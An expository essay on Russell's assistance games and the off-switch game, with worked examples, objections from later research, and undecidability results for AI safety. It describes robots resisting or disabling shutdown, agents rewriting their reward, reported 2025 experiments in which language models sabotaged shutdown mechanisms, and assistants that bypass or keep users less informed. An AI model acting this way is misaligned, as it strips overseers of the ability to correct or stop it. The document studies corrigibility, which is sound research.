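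A more capable machine makes this worse because it can find more extreme solutions, and it may also find ways to stop people from correcting it. A robot told to fetch coffee could resist being switched off even without a survival instinct, because it can't fetch the coffee if it's off. In IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell likened switching off such a machine to beating the Go program AlphaGo by putting stones on the right squares. Both are simple to describe, but the machine acts to prevent them.

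Russell's main present-day example is social media. In his essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell argues that algorithms designed to maximise clicks learn to make their users more predictable, and that this may contribute to extremism. The support he cites is a magazine article he co-wrote, so the example is better as an illustration than as evidence.

Russell traces the mistake to how AI researchers defined intelligence. They applied to machines the definition used for people, who count as intelligent to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives. But machines, unlike people, are not entitled to pursue their own objectives. He would rather have machines whose actions can be expected to achieve *our* objectives, which he calls beneficial machines.

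### The three principles

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell proposed three principles:

1. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
2. At the start, it is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its evidence about them comes ultimately from what people do.

These principles are for the people who design the machines, unlike Asimov's laws, which his robots had to obey. "Preferences" covers everything a person might care about, however far in the future, and "what people do" includes giving orders, making things and choosing not to act.

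The second principle is unusual. Since the 1980s, AI researchers had built systems that were uncertain about the state of the world and the effects of actions, but they had mostly assumed a known objective. There was a mathematical reason for this. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth −40 or 60 to a person. If the machine can never find out which, it may as well treat the action as worth the average, 10. Using the average fails once the machine can get more evidence, because it could then wait for that evidence and avoid the −40.

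The third principle also changes what a reward is. A reinforcement-learning system that receives its reward through a button has a reason to seize the button and hold it down, a failure known as wireheading. In Russell's 2017 slides, *Provably Beneficial AI*, pressing the button is instead a human action that provides information about the true reward. A machine that seized the button would gain nothing and lose that information.

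Russell's idea of what to prove became more definite over several years. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), an interviewer asked him about his goal of AI "provably aligned" with human values. An early set of slides by Russell proposed "Provably\* beneficial\* AI", with an asterisk after each of the first two words, and continued "Yes, but how?" The 2017 slides gave an answer:

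> Desired theorem: The human is provably better off with the robot

Russell planned to define a formal problem, *F*, and assume that the robot solves *F* arbitrarily well. Researchers would then prove a theorem for *F* that people are better off with the robot, a claim like saying that a diabetic is better off with an insulin pump. They would gradually move the framework towards reality. The plan postpones two large tasks, showing that a real machine solves *F* and showing that *F* resembles the machine's situation.

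### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed a candidate for *F* that Russell, a co-author, later called an "assistance game".

The original name refers to inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches someone act and infers what reward they are pursuing. This has two flaws as a way of giving machines good objectives. First, the machine adopts the person's reward as its own, so a robot that learns that people want coffee in the morning would try to get coffee for itself. Second, the method assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching, and so makes no effort to teach the machine. Someone who makes coffee efficiently never shows the robot where the spare beans are.

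An assistance game has two players, a human **H** and a robot **R**, and consists of:

- a set *S* of states of the world
- a set *A*ᴴ of actions for the human and a set *A*ᴿ for the robot
- a transition rule *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ), which gives the probability of each next state *s*′ after both players act in state *s*
- a set Θ of possible preferences, each described by a parameter θ
- a reward function *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ), which both players share
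- a probability distribution *P*₀ over the starting state and θ
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count

The game starts with a state and a value of θ drawn at random from *P*₀. Only the human sees θ, but both players know *P*₀. At each step they see the current state, choose their actions, observe each other's choice and receive the same reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on what a player has seen so far. The best pair of policies maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards.

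The human teaches and the robot learns, though this definition requires neither, because the robot earns more reward for both of them when it knows more about θ.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with a human who wants paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, and the robot at first considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The human goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

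Suppose θ is 0.49, so that the human slightly prefers staples. If she considers only her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that assumes she is doing this concludes that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples. The total is 1.02 + 45.90 = 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 on her own turn, but the robot can infer that she cares about both and make 50 of each, for a total of 1 + 50 = 51.

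With the best pair of policies, she makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ), which equals 51 at the lower limit. The robot has to know that she is choosing this way, so her action works partly as a message.

Asking questions helps the robot for the same reason. Suppose the human makes nothing, but the robot can ask her for θ before it starts. Without asking, its best choice is 50 of each, worth 50. If it knows θ, it can make 90 of the better item whenever that is worth more than 50, which raises the expected value to about 67.8. It should therefore ask if doing so uses up less than about 17.8 of that value, whereas a robot that already knew θ would have no reason to ask.

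Russell argues that a robot this uncertain can still be useful, even though fetching coffee could affect many things whose value it doesn't know. A request for coffee is evidence that coffee is worth more than the robot had thought, other things being equal. The robot's uncertainty about everything else doesn't matter as long as it leaves everything else alone, which is usually sensible because people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves. Weld and Etzioni's *dont-disturb* rule had a similar effect, but users had to write down what the softbot should not disturb.

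Russell's essay also lists a result close to the desired theorem. Under certain assumptions about *P*₀, a robot that solves an assistance game has non-negative value to people. One can see why if the robot has an action that leaves the world as it would be without a robot. Always taking that action is one of its possible policies, so the best pair of policies must do at least as well. But this guarantee holds only on average over the preferences in *P*₀, so a person with unusual preferences could still be worse off.

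Finding the best pair of policies is also hard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the game reduces to a problem for a single decision-maker who cannot see θ, with only |*S*| × |Θ| hidden states. They also proved that the robot can act optimally using only the current state and its current belief about θ. However, the number of actions in the reduced problem grows exponentially with the number of possible preferences. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the human knows everything relevant. They could then solve larger games, and the human's best policy still involved teaching.

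The 2016 paper also tested teaching in a simulation. One player steered a robot around a grid, and the robot then had to collect reward by itself from a random starting point. In the example shown, an "expert" demonstrator went straight to the highest-reward spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. An instructive demonstrator visited both high-reward areas. Over 500 random reward settings, instructive demonstrations gave better results than expert ones on every measure. The demonstrators were algorithms, so the results are evidence about the mathematics and not about how people teach. According to the paper, programming both players with a jointly optimal policy is infeasible because one of them is a person.

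### The off-switch game

Russell considers the off-switch "the core of the problem of control". Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues study it in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), using an assistance game with a single decision. The robot is considering an action worth *U* to the human. She knows *U*, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once without consulting her, which yields *U*, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also defer to her by telling her its plan and waiting, which yields *U* if she lets it proceed and 0 if she switches it off.

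Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example from *Human Compatible*. A digital assistant is deciding whether to book someone an expensive hotel, and estimates that the value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the assistant defers to her, there is a 60 per cent chance that she likes the hotel and approves, in which case the value is between 0 and 60, with an average of 30. Otherwise she refuses and the value is 0. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18 on average, which is more than booking at once or not booking at all.

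The advantage of deferring depends on what the robot believes:

| Robot's belief about *U* (uniform) | Act at once | Switch itself off | Defer | Advantage over next best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −60 to 40 | −10 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 0 | 18 | 8 |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 0 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 to 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

A robot that is 90 per cent sure of approval gains only 0.5 by asking, and one that rules out any harm gains nothing.

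#### The proof

A human who never errs approves the action if *U* is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. Deferring therefore yields the larger of *U* and 0, written max(*U*, 0).

1. For every possible value of *U*, max(*U*, 0) ≥ *U* and max(*U*, 0) ≥ 0.
2. Taking averages preserves both inequalities, so **E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)**, where E stands for the expected value under the robot's belief. The right-hand side is the value of the better alternative, so deferring is never worse than acting at once or switching off.
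3. If the robot gives some probability to *U* < 0, deferring is strictly better than acting, because it replaces those losses with zeros. If it gives some probability to *U* > 0, deferring is strictly better than switching off. If both are possible, deferring is the only best choice.

The advantage is either the probability of harm times the average harm or the probability of benefit times the average benefit, whichever is smaller. For the hotel, these are 0.4 × 20 = 8 and 0.6 × 30 = 18, so the advantage is 8.

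The theorem is a special case of a general result that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stress that the human's choice has to carry information about *U*. If she approved 60 per cent of plans at random, deferring would yield 0.6 × 10 = 6, while booking at once would yield 10. The assistant would therefore do better to book at once, and it would treat her ability to switch it off as a hazard to avoid.

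#### What the proof assumes

The proof is short because the game contains so much. It assumes that:

- The robot's only aim is the human's utility, and it chooses the option with the highest expected utility (which must be finite).
- The human knows whether the action is good for her, which means that she understands what the robot plans to do.
- She never errs in approving or refusing, and the robot is certain of this.
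- The robot hears her answer correctly and knows that it will.
- The robot keeps its word. If it decided afresh after hearing her answer, it would also have to update its beliefs correctly and be certain in advance of doing so, as Neth points out.
- Waiting costs nothing. If a delay cost more than 8, the assistant should book the hotel without asking.
- Asking doesn't change her preferences.
- The switch works, and being off is worth 0 whoever switches the robot off.
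- Her answer is the robot's only way to learn more about *U*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with another source might disable its switch, consult that source and then decide.
- There is one human, one robot and one decision.

The inequality holds for any belief the robot has, accurate or not, although the strict version requires the robot to consider both benefit and harm possible.

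Under these assumptions, if the robot defers, the human gets max(*U*, 0), which is never less than the 0 she gets with the robot off. This is the desired theorem for a single decision, and it holds for every value of *U*, not only on average. By 2019 Russell had dropped the word "desired", and the slide about the off-switch game read "Theorem: robot is provably beneficial". That is true of the robot in the game, but whether it is true of a robot in a hotel or a hospital depends on how many of the assumptions hold there. Human error, wrong priors and conflicts between several people can all make them false.

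Designers can't avoid this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that receives a noisy signal of what a customer wants. It produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the real uncertainty. An overconfident robot is hard to correct, but extra uncertainty made the simulated robot worse at choosing what to propose, even as it became more willing to defer. The loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

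### Benefit, control and transparency

Russell's proposal defines benefit by each person's own preferences. His 2017 slides referred to human "values", but by 2019 he had replaced this with "preferences". Under this definition, designers don't have to write down what is good for people, and things they might forget can still be covered. In the interview *The flaws that make today’s AI architecture unsafe*, Russell argues that people don't want to become so dependent on machines that they lose their own abilities, so a machine that follows the first principle would take this into account. Russell starts from people as they are, whereas Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition started from the wishes of idealised, better-informed people. However, Russell's 2019 slides propose giving no weight to sadism, envy and similar preferences, which is a moral judgement that the designer has to make.

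The approach to control changes more. Weld and Etzioni controlled their softbot from outside, with a rule that outranked its goal. Nate Soares and colleagues had studied how to adjust a robot's utility function so that it would accept being switched off. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this could at best make the robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. In an assistance game, the robot has a positive reason to leave the switch alone, because a person who uses it probably knows something that the robot doesn't.

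This is an elegant way to get control, but the robot defers only because deferring serves the person, and it will stop if it becomes convinced that ignoring her would serve her better. That should worry anyone who wants an off-switch mainly as insurance against mistakes in the robot's reasoning, because the same reasoning determines whether the robot lets itself be switched off.

Transparency plays little part in the slides of 2017 and 2019, which focus on helping the machine understand people. But the off-switch theorem requires some transparency, because the person can judge a plan only if she can tell what it would lead to. That is easy for a hotel booking but much harder for a long computer program or a new economic policy.

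Russell gave transparency more attention later, in *If We Succeed*, where he listed it among the advantages of systems that one can analyse as having knowledge and reasoning with it. One example is the monitoring system for the treaty that bans nuclear tests. It began as a probability model that took a few minutes to write, though it may handle hundreds of thousands of variables when running. Anyone who doubts its conclusions can look up the model's assumptions. Russell predicted that AI would swing back towards such systems within a decade, with neural networks mainly handling raw data from cameras and other sensors. By late 2026 this had not happened, and the leading systems were still large neural networks.

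Cheng reports that in his Oxford talk of February 2025, Russell wanted designers to stop relying on "a giant black box whose internal operations are mysterious" and to use "semantically rigorous representations", whose parts have definite meanings. He also doubted that artificial general intelligence would arrive within a decade, partly because the networks behind chatbots could not spend extra time on a hard question. By then, companies were already selling models that reasoned at length before answering.

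The case for meaningful parts doesn't depend on that forecast. The off-switch theorem is about a robot that has a probability distribution over a person's utility and maximises the expected value. To apply it to a real machine, someone must find that distribution inside the machine, or at least show that the machine behaves as if it had one. An engineer can point to the distribution in a system built from explicit probability models, but nobody can yet do so in a large neural network, even one that asks for permission. According to Cheng, Russell said at Oxford that the game shows it is possible to derive guarantees of a kind that might someday support provably beneficial AI, a more modest claim than the one on the 2019 slide.

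## Objections to assistance games and the answers so far, 2016 to 2026

The off-switch theorem assumes a single decision by one person who never makes a mistake. Researchers began relaxing these assumptions almost immediately, and some of the most awkward results came from Russell's own group at Berkeley.

### People who make mistakes

In the hotel example, with values from −40 to 60, booking at once is worth 10 on average and deferring is worth 18, because the person refuses every bad hotel. Suppose instead that she gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whatever the stakes. She then gets the good hotels' 0.6 × 30 = 18 only when she answers correctly, and suffers the bad hotels' 0.4 × 20 = 8 when she doesn't. Deferring is worth

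18(1 − *e*) − 8*e* = 18 − 26*e*.

That is more than 10 only if *e* is below 8/26, or about 0.31. If she errs more often than that, an assistant that works only for her benefit should book without asking.

The limit gets stricter as the assistant grows more confident. If it thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90, bad hotels subtract only 0.5 from the average value and good ones add 40.5, so it should stop asking once her error rate exceeds 0.5/41, or about 1.2 per cent, and few people are that reliable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that when a robot is certain of what she wants, deferring to her is optimal only if she is fully rational.

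They gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which plainly should not offer its passenger an off-switch. The objection therefore partly supports the theory, because a good assistant should overrule some people. But by the same reasoning, a machine will overrule a competent adult if it misjudges her competence.

The formula also assumes that she is as likely to approve a ruinous hotel as a slightly disappointing one. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Wängberg and colleagues, models a similar human, who is either fully rational or always picks the worse option. Real people probably make more of their mistakes on close calls, as does the human in the model Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used. Suppose she approves a hotel worth 10 about 73 per cent of the time and one worth 30 about 95 per cent of the time, with matching error rates for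 bad hotels. She then errs on about 14 per cent of hotels, and deferring to her is worth 16.5, compared with 14.4 if she made as many errors at random.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, treat the problem as a signalling game, in which a player with private information sends a message to another, who acts on it. Here a person's message is a set of her choices between options, with some noise when two options are close. The robot estimates her utility function from these choices and then acts, defers or does nothing. They proved that the robot always stays under the person's supervision if she is rational. If her judgement is noisy, it stays under supervision only if it represents its own uncertainty about her utility, and a system that outputs a single best estimate doesn't do this. But representing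 uncertainty isn't enough by itself, as the hotel figures show.

### A machine that has finished learning

An assistant that learns a person's preferences well will eventually have good reason to be confident about them. Suppose that after months of bookings it estimates that the next hotel is worth between 10 and 30 to her, and that she would wrongly reject it 5 per cent of the time. Booking at once is worth 20 on average and deferring is worth 0.95 × 20 = 19, so it books without asking. The assistant defers only while the person can still teach it something, which Yudkowsky called the "problem of fully updated deference".

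If the machine's beliefs are right, this is not a problem. She gets 20 instead of 19 and doesn't have to answer a question. Most people would want an assistant to reach that point.

The objection matters when the machine's beliefs are wrong in a way it doesn't consider. Suppose its designer thinks there is a probability *q* that the machine has misunderstood her and the hotel is really worth −30. By her estimate, booking at once is worth 20 − 50*q* and deferring is worth 19 − 20.5*q*, so the machine should defer if *q* is above about 3.4 per cent. But the machine's beliefs rule out any harm, so it books, even though the designer wanted an off-switch for this kind of case.

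### Errors in the design

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) worked through several games in which the programmers have made a mistake. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) In the simplest game, a robot chooses between a risky action and a safe one. The value of the risky action depends on the person's preference, θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. There is also a 10 per cent chance that the programmers have written a plus sign instead of a minus.

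| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Risky action, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, value in the faulty program | 2 | 54 |

The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person tells it, because it expects at least 2 from the risky action and only 1 from the safe one. In one game out of twenty, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, so she loses 50. This lowers her average by 2.5, which is more than all the other games can add to it. Letting her order a shutdown after the robot's first move changes nothing, because the faulty robot expects 54 from continuing. It can be quite certain about θ and still be wrong, because the mistake is in how it values θ.

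Sign errors do happen. In 2019 a bug at OpenAI flipped the sign of the reward in an overnight training run, and by morning the language model was producing sexually explicit text.

Carey then hard-coded the robot to shut down when told to. The person can now order the safe action, and order a shutdown if the robot disobeys. She gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if the robot can reach the risky outcome without passing the point at which the override applies, a faulty robot will do so. Carey considered giving the robot a large reward for shutting down, but then a working robot shuts itself down too. Compensating the robot for exactly what it would lose makes it indifferent to being shut down, so it will avoid the button for even the smallest gain.

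These games are built to go wrong, so they aren't evidence of how often real systems would. In 2017, Smitha Milli and colleagues, including Russell, had also suggested that the robot follow orders for a trial period and then check whether its model predicts those orders accurately. Carey answered that any such check catches some kinds of error and misses others. He wanted shutdown to depend on, for example, one small verified module rather than the machine's whole set of beliefs.

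In *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Everitt set out conditions under which an assistance-game agent provably never stays on when a vigilant person would have told it to stop. The agent must be able to infer the relevant hidden facts from what it observes, and must otherwise see everything the person sees. It must also control whether it shuts down, and the person must never ask for a shutdown needlessly. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so an agent that fails one might still obey.

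*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a negative result for agents that only maximise expected reward under their beliefs about the state of the world. Such an agent gets no reward for shutting down. If it can rewrite its reward to a constant more than twice the highest ordinary reward, shutting down is never its best option, however uncertain it is about its surroundings.

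Benavoli and colleagues therefore propose giving obedience to shutdown instructions lexical priority over other goals. The machine first compares its options by whether they obey a shutdown instruction, and considers the value of the task only to break ties. No payoff, however large, can then outweigh an order to stop. Weld and Etzioni ranked *dont-disturb* above the user's orders in the same way in 1994.

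The drawback is that strict priority also applies to tiny risks, so a machine that followed it literally would abandon any amount of useful work to make disobedience one-millionth less likely. Developers also have to make a real system follow the ranking. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments from 2025 in which leading language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which developers intend to take precedence over other instructions.

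### Reading preferences from behaviour

Russell's third principle makes human behaviour the ultimate evidence about human preferences. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that behaviour alone is not enough to distinguish what people want from how poorly they pursue it.

Suppose a "planner" *p*, which includes all of a person's habits and mistakes, turns a reward function *R* into behaviour, *p*(*R*). The opposite planner, −*p*, responds to any reward function as *p* would respond to its negative, so applying −*p* to −*R* also produces *p*(*R*). Someone who loses at chess might therefore want to win and be bad at winning, or want to lose and be good at losing, and no record of her games can show which is true. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because −*p* takes barely longer to describe than *p*.

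The standard reply is to add assumptions about people, for example that they usually choose better than chance, or that they make more mistakes when tired. We rely on much the same kind of assumptions to understand one another. This is a good reply, but the assumptions come from the designer and not from the data, and any proof that a machine benefits someone depends on them.

Benavoli and colleagues point out that even when a person chooses perfectly rationally, their preferences reveal the order of their options but not how far apart they are in value. Someone who would rather stay at home than go to a certain hotel might value the hotel at −4 or at −40, and the off-switch calculation depends on which. Choices between gambles can narrow the range.

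People may not have a ranking for some options. A person torn between a job near her parents and a better job abroad might pick one on Monday and the other on Friday. If a machine assumes that she has a complete ranking, it will count one of those answers as an error, and the more errors it counts, the less reason it has to defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues let people answer that they can't compare two options, and represent their preferences with several utility functions instead of one. Developers who train language models on human preferences usually force people to choose, so their data may make people look less rational than they are.

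### More than one person

Suppose a plan is worth 60 to Ann and −20 to Ben, and Ben holds the off-switch. Ben rationally refuses the plan. But it is worth 40 in total, so a machine that maximises the total has a reason to override his refusal. The off-switch theorem assumes that a refusal is evidence of harm, but when people's interests conflict, it may be evidence only of harm to the person refusing.

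A machine could instead protect whoever does worst, and then it should drop the plan. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for combining several people's preferences and notes that the results depend strongly on the rule used. In *Human Compatible*, Russell started from the rule of adding up everyone's preferences with equal weight. That rule still requires a common scale, because multiplying all of Ann's numbers by ten would change none of her choices but could change what the machine does to Ben.

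People also have a reason to misreport what they want. If three colleagues would like the office at 20, 21 and 24 degrees and the machine sets the average, the one who wants 24 can get it by asking for 31. If the machine uses the middle request, 21, exaggerating doesn't help, because moving a high request higher or a low one lower leaves the middle unchanged. However, the middle request doesn't reflect how strongly anyone feels. Cai and colleagues describe research on voting-like rules for training AI that reward honest reports, and conclude that designing such rules is part of alignment.

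None of this affects a machine whose actions matter to only one person. An insulin pump comes close to that, which is one reason it suits Russell's comparison so well, but a system that advises a government affects many people.

### Preferences that the machine can change

The standard assistance game draws θ once and keeps it fixed. A real assistant can influence what people want, and Russell himself criticizes social media algorithms for doing this.

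Suppose a music service can either play songs a listener values at 10 a day or spend a month training her taste towards blander songs, which she will then value at 15 a day. If the service counts her later preferences, it should retrain her. If it counts only her original ones, it should still play her the songs she liked at sixteen when she is sixty, and treat any change in her taste as a mistake. Most people would reject both policies. They would accept some influences on their taste but not others, and someone has to write that distinction into the specification.

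Cai and colleagues list changing values among the main challenges for alignment. They describe a model in which a person's values are a hidden state that changes over time, and the machine's score depends on the whole history of events. This allows a designer to penalise manipulation, but the model does not define what counts as manipulation.

### When each side knows something different

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-authored, kept the perfectly rational person and the shared payoff but dropped the assumption that the person has all the information the machine has.

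In their main example, an assistant has some code that will delete files for its user. It can see whether the code is of a legacy or a modern type, but only she knows which version of the operating system she has. All four combinations are equally likely, and the payoffs from running the code are:

| Her operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

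If the assistant always asks, the human can base her decision only on her version. The code is worth −1 on average with version 1.0, so she refuses, and 2 on average with version 2.0, so she approves. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. She can then infer from the question that the code is modern, and she approves only on version 2.0. The expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best policy therefore includes bypassing her, even though she never errs.

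Garber and colleagues proved that the assistant may defer less when the human knows more, the opposite of what one might expect. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always asks when the human can see only the first digit of the version number. When she can see the whole number, the assistant runs one type of code without asking, and the expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Her extra information lets them divide the work better, in a way that requires the assistant to ask less often.

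If the assistant can tell her everything it has observed, there is always a best policy in which it defers every time. In the first example, it only has to say which type of code it has, and deferring is then worth (3 + 5)/4 = 2. This is a good argument for transparency, but Garber and colleagues constructed games in which adding one possible message turns an assistant that always defers into one that almost never does. They also found that if she ignores what the assistant's behaviour implies, giving her more information can lower the payoff, which would give the assistant a reason to keep her less informed.

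Garber and colleagues worry about these policies even though, by definition, they give the human the highest expected payoff. Their reason is that the payoff may leave out some of what she cares about, and then she would want the chance to refuse. Their game also has a single round and no penalty for asking for feedback. The incentives could be worse over many rounds with questions that take time.

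### Solving larger games

Another objection, until recently, was that nobody knew how to play large assistance games. Most experiments had about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), again including Russell, built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house in a version of the computer game Minecraft, and an assistant helps without having seen the plan. Both players gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose a point for each wrong one.

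An ordinary reinforcement-learning method failed because most of the blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to place almost none. AssistanceZero instead trains a neural network to predict the plan and the person's next actions, then uses these predictions to search through possible moves, much as AlphaZero does in chess.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tested AssistanceZero with a simulated person, who needed 245 building actions alone and 179 with its help. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert reduced this by only about four actions. They then tested AssistanceZero with real players, who rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, against 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections, often removing the other wrong blocks after a player removed one or two.

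This answers the complaint that assistance games are too hard to be useful, at least for a task with clear goals. It doesn't provide a guarantee, because the assistant is a neural network that learned to help a simulated person, whom Laidlaw and colleagues modelled on 18 recorded sessions with five people. Models that assumed people pursue their goals almost perfectly were poor at predicting what the players did, and the best models combined imitation with planning.

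In one of the earlier, unsuccessful attempts, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for blocks it placed itself. They warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by stopping the person from building.

They suggest training chatbots in a similar way. One language model would play a user with a task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it by the end of the conversation. The assistant would then have a reason to ask questions and would gain nothing by fooling the user, though it might still learn to fool the judge.

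Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, gave the first efficient learning methods that come with a proof. Their game lasts for *T* rounds. In each round the person has a preference, which may differ from the last one, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then receive a reward between 0 and 1. The benchmark is the best fixed pair of policies that anyone could have picked with hindsight. They proved that, on average,

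total reward ≥ (1 − 1/e) × benchmark − a shortfall that grows roughly as *T*^(3/4).

Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718…, not the error rate, so the fraction is about 63 per cent. The shortfall per round shrinks towards zero, but halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the two players agree beforehand on a code that links sequences of her actions to policies for the assistant, the total shortfall grows only as √*T*, ignoring logarithms, and halving the shortfall per round takes only about four times as many rounds.

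"Optimal" here means only that no method can improve on the √*T* growth, apart from the logarithms, and that no efficient method can guarantee a fraction higher than 63 per cent in every game. The second limit holds unless a large class of problems that computer scientists think are hard turns out to be easy. For example, if the person's actions serve only as signals and there are ten of them, the assistant can have at most ten different responses, and choosing the ten that suit the most preferences is a well-known hard problem. Particular games may be much easier.

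The theorem also needs several assumptions:

- The assistant sees the reward after every round.
- The person follows a particular learning algorithm, although the assistant can use any of a broad class.
- Her preferences don't depend on what happened in earlier rounds. If an opponent could choose them in response to the players' past behaviour, then in some games with three preferences and two signals the players would lose at least *T*/6 against the benchmark, however they learned.

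The last condition rules out an assistant that changes the user's preferences. The second condition is also hard to accept outside a simulation, because people don't run optimisation algorithms when they ask for help.

Even under these assumptions, the result does not establish the theorem Russell wanted, that a person is provably better off with the robot. Suppose she could earn 0.9 a round if the assistant did nothing, and the best pair of policies would earn 1. The result guarantees only about 0.63 a round, so the assistant could meet the guarantee and still leave her worse off.

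### Russell in October 2026

In October 2026 Russell said that perfect alignment was out of reach. He was commenting on OpenAI's decision to scrap the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra. The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* quotes him as saying the decision was "about time". InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian article about the interview, reports that he first used the term "alignment" for AI's goals in 2014 and now regrets it. He thinks the term has led people to believe that the only solution is a machine that knows exactly what we want, which he considers unattainable. He also criticised a proposal from Anthropic's leaders to slow AI development, and would rather have governments certify models before release, as they do airliners.

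This mostly restates his original aim. Under his second principle, the machine already started out uncertain about human preferences, and a machine perfectly aligned from the start would have nothing to learn from being switched off. He has given up the word "alignment" and the idea of a finished machine that people can leave to run by itself.

The call for certification is a bigger change, because it would require evidence about a particular product instead of a theorem about an ideal robot. Regulators certify an airliner after long trials and analysis show that dangerous failures are rare enough, without requiring proof that passengers benefit from flying. A similar certificate for AI would be closer to the claim that an insulin pump keeps glucose above 4 mmol/L than to the claim that the pump benefits its wearer.

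## Impossibility results applied to AI, 2015 to 2026

Logicians have known since the 1930s that no method can check every program, and since the mid-2010s several researchers have argued that this rules out any guarantee about advanced AI. Most of the theorems they cite are sound, but their implications for a particular AI system are much less clear.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will finish or run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that the problem is undecidable, which means that no program can answer it correctly in every case.

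Suppose a program *D* could always tell correctly whether a given program halts on a given input. Someone could then write another program, *G*, which takes a program's code as its input and uses *D* to check whether that program would halt when run on its own code. If *D*'s answer is "halts", *G* goes into an endless loop. If the answer is "runs for ever", *G* stops. When *G* is run on its own code, it does the opposite of whatever *D* predicts, so no program can always be right about halting. Like Löb's theorem, the proof relies on self-reference.

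Anyone can confirm that a program halts by running it until it stops. But no procedure can eventually confirm every case in which a program runs for ever. If one existed, running it alongside the program would solve the halting problem, because one of the two would always finish.

In 1953 the logician Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result to every "non-trivial" property of what programs do, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example that no program can determine, for every program, whether it ever outputs the letter X. Rice's theorem covers only behaviour, so it's still easy to check whether a program's code is longer than a hundred lines.

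### Solve this puzzle, then open the safe

Suppose that an AI system writes small programs and a gatekeeper has to decide from the code whether each one may run. The only rule is that a program must never open the safe. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, uses this setting to explain why the gatekeeper cannot always succeed. Consider a program with two steps:

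1. Run program *M* on input *w*, with no access to the safe.
2. If *M* finishes, open the safe.

If *M* halts on *w*, the program goes on to step 2, which makes it unsafe, but if *M* runs for ever, the program never reaches that step. The program is therefore safe exactly when *M* never halts on *w*.

Anyone can write such a program for any *M* and *w* by filling in a template. A gatekeeper that judged every program correctly would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. No gatekeeper can eventually approve every safe program and no unsafe ones either, even if it never has to give a verdict on the unsafe ones. It would then confirm every case in which *M* never halts, which is also impossible.

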